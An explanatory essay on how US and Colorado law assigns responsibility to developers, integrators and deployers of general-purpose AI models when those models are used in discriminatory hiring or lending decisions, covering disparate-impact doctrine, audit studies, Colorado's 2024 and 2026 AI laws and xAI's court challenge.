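# Can developers of general-purpose AI models foresee and prevent discriminatory uses?

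## Who is responsible when a general-purpose model is used to decide about people

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many tasks, which other companies can build into their own products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model that drafts letters and writes code can read job applications and recommend whom to interview, or read loan files and recommend whether to lend. Such recommendations inform what lawmakers call consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care or public services. The United States and the European Union forbid race and sex discrimination in most of these decisions, whether or not a computer is involved.

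General-purpose models make those laws harder to apply because one firm trains the model and another uses it to make decisions about people. The company that trained the model may never have dealt with the employer that uses it to screen applicants, and may not know that the employer exists. Whether that company could have foreseen or prevented a discriminatory use depends on what it knows, and others hold most of the facts that reveal discrimination.

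### Developer, integrator and deployer

The developer is the company that makes the model. An integrator builds a product, such as a CV-screening program, on another company's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, such as an employer or a bank. One company can have more than one of these roles, and sometimes there is no integrator.

The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it on any number of invented applicants, but does not know the vacancy, the real applicants or, in most cases, who got the job. An integrator knows the prompt (the written instructions that go to the model with each CV) and which of an applicant's details its product passes on. Only the deployer sees who applied, the interviews and references that also went into the decision, how far down a ranking it read, and the outcome.

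Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's selection guidelines, employers should keep records showing the effect of their tests and other selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). Developers do not routinely receive comparable information. Employers may also keep fewer of these records in future. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in 2026 that the EEOC planned to propose dropping the record-keeping requirement, but suggested that employers continue collecting the data.

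Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) warned in *What's in a Name?* that an integrator or deployer who removes race and sex from a model's input may not prevent discrimination, because names carry much of the same information and removing names too can make a product worse. They called for audits at deployment as well as during development.

### Four routes from model to decision

How much the developer learns depends on the route by which its model reaches the deployer.

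In situation A, an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, with no integrator involved. The text passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle notice that somebody is hiring, but the conversation may well end before the employer decides anything.

In situation B, an integrator builds a CV screener on the model without telling the developer. The integrator is the developer's customer, but the developer doesn't know the employers who use the screener. Requests from hundreds of employers may arrive under a single account, each inside a prompt the developer never tested.

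Situation C is different because the developer knows the purpose. It markets the model for hiring, or contracts with a lender that will use it to assess applicants. The developer can ask the lender about those applicants before the system goes live and bargain for outcome data afterwards.

In situation D, a firm downloads open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which some developers publish for anyone to run) and fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on the firm's own loan records. When the firm runs the model on its own machines, nothing passes through the developer's servers. The model that assesses borrowers also differs slightly from the one the developer tested, and if the loan records reflect past discrimination, the fine-tuned model can reproduce it.

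### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law has two definitions of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A CV screener instructed to mark down women would be a clear example. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

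The founding case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

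The usual first check for disparate impact compares groups' selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a screener passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants is 70% of the rate for white applicants, so the screener fails the check. It would have had to pass at least 40 Black applicants to meet the threshold.

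The rule is rough, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If 5 of 10 people are selected from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is only 0.60, but a difference of two people in such small groups could easily be chance. If the figures are 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000, the ratio of 0.90 passes, but chance is no longer a believable explanation. Such a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

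The employer in situation A asked for a ranking, which has no selection rate until the employer decides how many candidates to select. Suppose the model ranks 100 men and 100 women. If the top 20 places go to 14 men and 6 women, an employer who interviews 20 people selects 14% of the men and 6% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.43. If the top 100 places go to 52 men and 48 women, an employer who interviews 100 people gets a ratio of 0.92. The model's output is identical in both cases, and the developer has no way of knowing how many people the employer interviewed. Later stages of hiring can also widen or close the gap. Federal agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually take no action over its separate components. This is an enforcement choice, however, and the statute contains no such defence.

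In court, the ratio is only the start of a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers to the executive branch, lays out the test. The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A developer can add little about whether a practice is job-related because it does not know the job. But it may know more than anyone about alternatives, such as a different prompt or a newer version of the model.

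It is unclear how long the federal government will keep applying this body of law. In the same opinion, written for the EEOC in June 2026, the Office called the commission's guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make race-based decisions to keep their numbers balanced, and that disparate impact should count only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that view, an employer that adjusts a screener to even out racial pass rates may itself be discriminating.

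The EEOC has moved towards withdrawing the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The regulatory agenda that Ogletree Deakins summarised projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Title VII would not change, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, but employers would lose the official method for proving that a test is job-related.

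The federal retreat has gone further in lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed all references to disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, notes that the regulation had included an "effects test" since 1977. It is still unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. A developer trying to predict whether a model with unequal results across groups will count as discriminatory therefore faces legal as well as statistical uncertainty.

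### Correspondence audits and the human baseline

Correspondence audits test for hiring discrimination with invented applicants, because employers seldom admit to discriminating and the people they hire may differ from those they reject in ways that researchers cannot see. Researchers write realistic applications, randomly assign names that signal race or sex, send the applications to real vacancies and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

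Earlier audits sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but actors are expensive, know what the study is for, and never differ only in race. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent CVs instead. They picked distinctive names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not associate with the expected race. They sent nearly 5,000 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements got four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each pair.

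Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 CVs to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger CV raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white-sounding names but by much less for African-American-sounding names, so the gap was wider among applicants with better credentials.

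Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a scale that let them compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They sampled up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points. Differences in this gap between firms probably had little to do with screening software, since the gap varied little with which outside company ran a firm's hiring website. The result is a fair baseline for human recruiters' behavior.

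The four-fifths rule is meant for real applicants, but it can also be applied to these results. The 2004 callback rates give a ratio of about 0.67, which clearly fails. The 2022 contact rates give 0.92, which passes comfortably, even though the gap in those rates is almost impossible to attribute to chance.

Firms also varied widely around the average. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is expected to be a false positive. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not significant, because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out.

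Researchers disagree about which kind of discrimination such an audit detects. Kline and colleagues treat it as disparate treatment because the employer's decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race. Salinas and colleagues, who adapted the method to language models, say that the audit isolates the effect of a name and not of race, so a gap may amount to disparate impact, depending on whether it has a justification. The data give the first reading some support for human employers. Kline and colleagues found no significant difference in contact rates among first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that employers responded mainly to the race and sex the names conveyed.

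An audit with matched CVs can miss unequal outcomes between groups, and that limitation matters more for a developer than this dispute does. A screener that marks down gaps in employment would give both members of every matched pair the same score and pass the audit. It could still reject far more women than men in a real pool of applicants if more of the women had taken time out to raise children.

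### Reasonable care and three kinds of foresight

Discrimination law mostly concerns the employer or lender. Negligence, an older area of law, can also reach companies further up the supply chain. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, describes it as a fault-based theory that requires people to act with proper care. The duty does not depend on a contract. A Lawfare article on frontier AI developers explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so in principle a developer could owe it to a job applicant it has never heard of. But the general duty covers harm to a person's body or property, with only limited duties for other injuries, and a lost interview or refused loan does not fit that rule well. This gap is one reason a legislature might write a duty of care against discrimination into a statute, as Colorado did in 2024.

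"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, meaning what a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated. A developer is therefore not to blame for a freak result, but it cannot plead ignorance if it never looked. Foreseeability alone does not create liability. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand put the test for negligence as B < P × L: a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts look to reasonable practice and not merely common practice, so a developer that skips bias tests cannot rely on its competitors having skipped them too. The ALI Adviser has published the argument that negligence suits general-purpose models better than rival doctrines because it is flexible enough to cover both a developer that entrusts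 a sound model to a particular customer, which is close to situation C, and one that publishes its weights, as in situation D.

A developer can easily foresee that some customers will use its model for hiring or lending. Salinas and colleagues already listed recruiting among the everyday uses of language models, so the maker of a popular chatbot could reasonably be expected to foresee situation A. In situation C, the developer knows about the use because it is written into the contract.

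A developer can expect that some deployments out of thousands will discriminate, but predicting whether a given one will is much harder. That depends on the applicants, the prompt, the cut-off, the later stages and the employer's justification, and in situations A, B and D the developer lacks most or all of this information. Kline and colleagues aimed to send 1,000 applications to each employer before they judged individual firms. A developer who knows only that some deployments will discriminate cannot tell which customer to cut off. That knowledge may still be enough to call for general precautions such as testing and warnings, because negligence law covers risks to a class of people and does not require a named victim.

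The direction and size of the bias are even harder to predict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that both changed with the model and its release date. A developer that assumes a model has the bias familiar from human recruiters, and corrects for it, could make the bias worse in a model that already leans the other way. In situation C, the developer can check first by running the lender's prompts on the lender's past applicants. In situation D, it would have to predict the effect of training data it has never seen.

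## Colorado's 2024 duty of care and why it never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), which gave AI developers a duty of this kind. The law also covered organisations that use AI to make consequential decisions. The legislature repealed the developers' duty of care in May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. Its wording still shows how hard it is to say what the maker of a general-purpose model should have foreseen.

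### What the act asked of developers

The act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. The word "unlawful" tied the act to existing discrimination law, so it did not outlaw every statistical gap between groups.

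A system was high-risk if, once in use, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The classification depended on how the deployer used the system, regardless of what the developer had built it for. Even an AI-written summary of a CV could be a substantial factor if the employer relied on it.

The duty of care was narrower than this definition suggests, because it covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". A draft amendment from the Colorado General Assembly would have required developers to use reasonable care against any foreseeable risk of discrimination, including risks from uses they had never wanted. The final act kept that broader wording only for deployers.

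Developers also had to give information to deployers and to any other developer of the same system. They had to describe the system's reasonably foreseeable uses, intended or not, and its known harmful uses. They also had to summarise the training data, disclose known limitations, explain how they had tested for discrimination before release and what they had done to address it, and give instructions for use and monitoring. Developers could provide much of this in model cards, the short technical profiles they publish with their models. They did not have to disclose trade secrets.

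The deployer had parallel duties:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Against foreseeable discrimination from intended and contracted uses | Against any foreseeable discrimination |
| Main paperwork | Documentation for deployers and other developers | A risk-management programme, plus an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Statement on its website | Its types of high-risk system and how it manages their risks | The same for the systems it uses, plus the information it collects |
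| People affected | No duty specific to consequential decisions | Notice before the decision; after an adverse one, reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal |
| Notice to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning, from its own tests or a credible deployer report, that a system in use had discriminated | Within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated |

If a developer's own tests showed that discrimination had happened, or was reasonably likely to have happened, the law would have required the developer to warn the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

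In the impact assessment, the deployer had to set out what it used the system for, what data went in, how it measured performance, how it monitored the results and whether it foresaw any discrimination. The developer had to supply the information the deployer needed, but the deployer did not have to send the developer the finished assessment or its hiring and lending outcomes. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to tell the attorney general, but not the company whose model it was using. Unless a deployer volunteered a report or a contract required one, the developer would have had to rely on its own tests.

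The act presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the section on developers and any rules the attorney general added. The attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence of carelessness. The drafting was circular because that section included the duty of care itself, but the drafters presumably meant the documentation and disclosure requirements.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so rejected applicants could not sue under it. A developer had a defence if it followed a recognised risk-management framework and fixed a violation it had found through user feedback, internal review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

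### Chatbots and the four situations

The act exempted some technologies from its high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets and software that answers questions in natural language, such as a chatbot, if it had an "accepted use policy" that prohibited generating discriminatory or harmful content. A technology lost this exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, which was already the act's definition of a high-risk system. A chatbot that ranked CVs for an employer was therefore high-risk even if its policy prohibited discriminatory content.

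The required policy would have done little to prevent discrimination in hiring anyway. It had to prohibit discriminatory content, but a ranked list of applicants does not look discriminatory to someone who sees only the list. The act did not require developers to prohibit using chatbots for hiring.

A developer in situation A, where an employer pastes CVs into a chatbot, would still have had good reason to prohibit that use. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, later challenged the act in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes terms that forbid consumers from using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as employment, credit and housing. An employer that used the consumer version to choose whom to interview would probably have broken those terms. Hiring would then have been neither an intended nor a contracted use, so xAI could have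 argued that it owed no duty of care, but it would still have had to document hiring as a foreseeable use.

The employer would have borne most of the risk. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the risk programme and the impact assessment only if they used the system for the purposes the developer had disclosed and met other conditions. A small firm that ignored the chatbot's terms would have lost that exemption too.

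The duty was least clear in situation B, where an integrator builds a CV screener without telling the model's developer. The integrator would itself have been a developer with a duty of care. Whether the model's developer also owed one depended on its contract. xAI's business terms prohibit unlawful and harmful uses in general but, unlike its consumer terms, do not expressly prohibit high-stakes decisions. The act did not define "contracted", so it is unclear whether the word covered a use that the terms merely allowed. It is also unclear whether a use had to be both intended and contracted, or just one of the two. On the narrowest reading, a model developer could have avoided the duty by selling access to its model without mentioning hiring.

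xAI did not keep quiet. It told the court that human resources staff can use Grok to screen CVs and that business customers already use it to make consequential decisions. The company had a motive for saying so, because it could sue only if the act applied to it. Even so, a developer that describes these uses in a court filing can hardly claim that it could not foresee them.

A careful developer in situation B could have asked business customers to declare any consequential use, published the results of tests on invented CVs, and told integrators to repeat those tests with their own prompts. It is unclear whether that would have been enough. The attorney general had the power to issue rules on the documentation and the presumption, but had not issued final ones by late April 2026.

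Situation C was the easiest, because a developer that contracts with a lender to assess applicants plainly intends that use. The developer could have run the lender's prompts on past applications before launch, given the lender the results and made outcome reporting a term of the contract. The lender might have been exempt, because the act treated banks as compliant if their regulators already examined their use of AI under equivalent rules. That exemption also covered a bank's affiliates, but not an outside developer. The similar exemption for insurers did cover developers.

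In situation D, where a lender downloads a model's weights, the act would still have applied to the original developer, because it covered systems that developers give away as well as those they sell. The developer could have published the documentation alongside the weights. But it would have had to warn only the deployers it knew of, and it might not have known of any who downloaded the model. The lender would have become a developer itself if its fine-tuning created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, as training on biased loan records easily could. The act set no point at which the original developer's responsibility for the altered model ended.

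### Two years of failed repairs

Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the bill when he signed it on 17 May 2024, after it went through the legislature in about four weeks. According to the National Law Review, he urged lawmakers in his signing letter to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. In passages that xAI later quoted, he worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation, and he objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The second objection applies equally to disparate-impact law, which has covered employers since *Griggs*.

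Within weeks Polis, the attorney general Philip Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the act, but they could not agree with the rest of the legislature on how. A 2025 amending bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have abolished the duty of care and the notices to the attorney general while keeping most of the documentation. It would also have released two groups of developers from all their duties except the rule that consumers must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. The first group was developers that published open weights. The second, released from 2027, was developers that did not promote their systems for consequential decisions, or whose contracts prohibited such uses and left compliance to the deployer.

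The bill, which failed, would have removed most of the original developer's responsibility in situations A, B and D. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot watch what a lender does with them, which was a practical reason to exempt open weights. But the developer can still test the model before release, and the bill would have freed it even from describing those tests.

In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several members of Colorado's congressional delegation asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027. At a special session in August, lawmakers considered replacing most of the act with lighter transparency rules, but agreed only to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic" that month.

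In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the federal government singled out Colorado's act, warned that it might force AI models to produce false results, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 Polis released a new draft. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the draft would make developers liable for discriminatory results when deployers used the technology as designed, and deployers liable when they modified it or used it in a way the developer had not intended. No legislator had introduced the draft when xAI sued on 9 April.

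### xAI's arguments

xAI based its main argument on free speech. Choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and writing its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it) are editorial choices, the company argued, and the First Amendment protects them as it protects the design of a video game. A duty to prevent disparate impact would force xAI to retrain Grok to promote Colorado's views on fairness. The disclosure rules would compel speech a second time, because xAI would have to describe its work against bias in terms that it rejects.

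The two sides suspended the case less than three weeks later, so Colorado never had to give a full reply in court. It could have found some replies in the act itself. A developer could have excluded hiring from its duty of care by contract, without changing its model's output. The act also disclaimed any obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech, although it left the courts to decide which obligations those were. And xAI overstated its case when it said that taking reasonable care always means altering the model's training or design. A developer can also take care by publishing test results and warning its customers, though xAI would have called that compelled speech as well.

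The outcome of xAI's challenge to the disclosure requirements was hard to predict. xAI could cite a 2025 decision in which the same Colorado court applied the strictest constitutional test to compelled statements about a product's risks. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that a court had refused xAI a preliminary injunction in a similar California case.

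xAI also called the act too vague to follow. It complained that nobody could tell what "reasonable care", "historical discrimination" or a "credible report" meant. The first complaint is weak, because courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to all sorts of businesses for a very long time. Others have an answer in the text. xAI asked whether a single consumer's report would trigger the 90-day notice, but the act mentions only reports from deployers and the developer's own tests. The company had a better target in "intended and contracted uses", the phrase that decided whether it owed a duty at all. Yet when it attacked the duty of care as vague, it quoted the duty without those words.

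The argument about interstate commerce was stronger. Under the Constitution, a state may not directly regulate business conducted wholly in other states, or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan. The act would have applied to xAI in that case because xAI does business in Colorado. Colorado could have replied that state laws may have effects elsewhere, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. xAI acknowledged that ruling but argued that the act regulated out-of-state transactions directly.

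xAI disputed the act's local benefit, pointing out that the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination and that existing laws already prohibited it. The lack of findings was a weakness, but the existing laws are aimed mainly at employers, lenders and landlords, and the act would have also covered the companies that supply them with AI systems.

### The federal intervention and the repeal

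The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court allowed it to join, according to *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

Citing the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, the department objected to making developers prevent unintentional disparate impact. Two months later, its Office of Legal Counsel similarly argued that Title VII liability for unequal results encourages race-based decisions. xAI also warned that developers might overcorrect. That can happen, but developers can also reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race or sex, for example by telling a CV screener to ignore gaps in employment.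 The act covered only impact that was already unlawful, so the department was largely objecting to disparate-impact law itself.

xAI also objected to an exemption in the act, under which using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. xAI claimed that a developer could escape the duty of care by building a model for that purpose. This reads the exemption too broadly, because it covers efforts to widen a pool but not the choice of people from it. Title VII and other federal laws would also still have applied. The objection had some force against the exemption, since a recruitment campaign that targets people by race treats them differently by race. It had much less force against the duty of care, which could have worked without the exemption.

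Weiser did not test these replies in court. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request from Weiser and xAI to pause the case and bar Weiser from enforcing the act, the National Law Review reported. xAI was to file a new request for an injunction, and an amended complaint if necessary, within 28 days of either final rules from the attorney general or a replacement law.

Colorado's legislature replaced the act before it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a 14 May update from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 that week, repealing significant portions of the act and delaying it further. Governor Polis announced that he would sign the bill, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a commentary the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote the day after the vote. The new law dropped the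 developer's general duty of care and concentrated on narrower obligations, such as notices to consumers.

Federal courts normally treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot unless the replacement does the same harm, so xAI would need to show that the new law harms it too. In mid-June 2026, about when the 28 days ran out, Law360's case page, *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), still listed nothing after the April pause. The legislature repealed the duty before any court decided whether a state may impose it.

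## Colorado's 2026 law, which ties a developer's liability to intended use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 act. Under the new law, a developer can share liability for a discriminatory decision only if the deployer used the developer's system in a way that the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law contains no duty of care, and whether the developer could have foreseen some other use no longer matters. Governor Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), and it applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

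Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* describes the bill as virtually identical to the draft that the governor's working group released in March, with one exception. Advocacy groups and industry groups were each divided over the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which covers a Senate hearing on 5 May, lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association in favour. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. BSA, a software trade group, had reservations about the bill but welcomed its lighter disclosure duties for developers.

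### Which systems the law covers

The law defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. ADMT is "covered", and the law's duties apply, only when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking candidates or narrowing the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

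Colorado's threshold for covered ADMT is fairly low. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's ADMT rules, which also start on 1 January, apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A Colorado employer that reads a model's ranking and then makes its own decision may still be using covered ADMT.

Unlike the 2024 act, the new law excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, unless they also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. A summary that ends with "limited management experience" arguably contains an inference, and the same chatbot will write a summary or a ranking depending on what the recruiter asks for.

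The law has a separate exclusion for general chatbots, with two conditions. The first is that the technology "is not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision. The second is that the developer's acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model, prohibits using the chatbot's output in such decisions. This second condition goes further than the 2024 act's exemption, which required a ban on discriminatory content, and some existing policies may not meet it. For example, xAI's consumer terms forbid high-stakes *automated* decisions, but a recruiter who reads a chatbot's ranking of candidates before choosing one could argue that the decision wasn't automated.

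### Who counts as a developer

A company is a developer if it makes a covered ADMT commercially available, or if it modifies a system so substantially that the system becomes covered. The maker of a component, such as the language model inside a CV screener, is also a developer if the component was designed, marketed or otherwise meant to be part of a covered ADMT.

The law excludes some companies that meet this definition. The maker of a component is not a developer if somebody integrated the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's "actual knowledge", which normally means what the maker in fact knew, not what it should have known. An earlier developer no longer counts as one if an unaffiliated company modifies its system and thereby changes the system's intended, documented or marketed use. A company that builds a system for internal purposes and does not offer it to others for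 consequential decisions is not a developer, although it can still be a deployer.

Wherever the law draws the boundary of a developer's responsibility, it uses a list of words such as "marketed", "configured" and "contracted". The list changes from one provision to the next:

| Link between the system and consequential decisions | Defeats the chatbot exclusion | Makes a component's maker a developer | Can trigger the duty to supply documents | Can make the developer liable |
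|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intended | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documented | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marketed or advertised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contracted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sold or licensed | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of these differences look like drafting accidents, but they could matter. If a developer's technical documentation describes a hiring use, but the developer never marketed or sold the model for hiring, it could share liability for discrimination even though it never owed the employer any documents.

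### What developers must disclose

Section 6-1-1702 sets out what a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
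- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected

The developer must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time and keep records for at least three years.

The new law drops the 2024 act's requirements to describe bias tests and report discrimination to the attorney general, and it doesn't require developers to test for bias. Deployers no longer have to do impact assessments, and they still don't have to send developers their hiring or lending outcomes. A deployer must notify people before it uses covered ADMT on them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

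Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks the company can fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

In August 2026 the attorney general's office proposed more detailed requirements in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft would require a developer to name the types of consequential decision for which its system is and is not intended, and to cite its legal authority for withholding any information. The draft's rule on developers' disclosures does not require bias tests either. But it would help developers limit their own liability, because a developer that listed hiring as an unintended use could cite that disclosure as evidence in a later lawsuit.

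### How the law divides liability

Section 6-1-1707 deals with discrimination lawsuits. Suppose a rejected applicant sues under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act over a decision that a CV screener influenced, and proves unlawful discrimination. The developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the screener in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and only if the screener materially influenced the unlawful decision. If the employer used it in any other way, the developer is not liable under this section, even if that use was predictable.

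If the developer is liable, the court divides liability between the developer and the employer according to their relative fault. For example, if the damages are $100,000 and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the developer, the developer owes $30,000. If the employer goes bankrupt, the applicant may never collect the other $70,000. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so the applicant could have collected the full amount from either one. The new law does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits.

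Courts may find it difficult to weigh a developer's fault because the law lists no factors for doing so. In a negligence case, a court can compare how careless each party was. But an employer can be liable for disparate impact without having been careless, and this law puts no duty of care on the developer. A court might instead ask who wrote the prompt, who chose the cut-off and who knew about the disparity.

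It is also unclear whether the applicant can sue the developer. The Colorado House Democrats said that both developers and deployers may be liable for violating existing anti-discrimination law, and the text supports them. But the text creates no new private right of action. If the older laws apply only to employers, a software company could argue that it has no liability for section 1707 to limit or divide. An employer facing a lawsuit can try to bring the developer in as another party, because the law does not change the ordinary rules on joining parties.

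The last part of the section voids certain indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal liabilities. A hiring-software company cannot make an employer pay the company's share of damages for discrimination under Colorado law, and an employer cannot shift its share to the company. Both may still buy insurance. But a developer that has met its documentation duties can keep its indemnity against uses it did not intend, market or contract for. A general-purpose developer whose terms make customers pay for misuse could therefore still enforce those terms.

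CCIA, a trade association of communications and technology firms, complained in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that the ban on some indemnities conflicts with standard contracts between sophisticated companies. It asked the attorney general to clarify which indemnities remain lawful and how far the exception for developers extends.

### The four situations under the new law

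In situation A, an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. If the employer then interviews the top-ranked candidates, the ranking has materially influenced the decision. The chatbot's developer is safe from liability under section 1707 as long as it did not itself intend, document or advertise hiring as a use.

The result would be stranger for the employer. If the chatbot exclusion applied, the chatbot would not be ADMT, and the employer would owe applicants no notice, explanation or human review. The employer would have avoided these duties by breaking the chatbot's terms. The words "by a person" in the exclusion avoid this result if they include the employer, who plainly intended to use the chatbot for hiring.

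CCIA asked for a rule that a developer keeps its exclusion despite a deployer's independent configuration or intent, if the developer did not share that intent. Developers have little need for this rule because their liability under section 1707 already depends on what they themselves intended or did. But the exclusion defines which technology the law covers, so the rule could also release the employer. By contrast, the advocacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), asked the attorney general to confirm that the law applies when somebody uses ChatGPT to generate a score for a decision.

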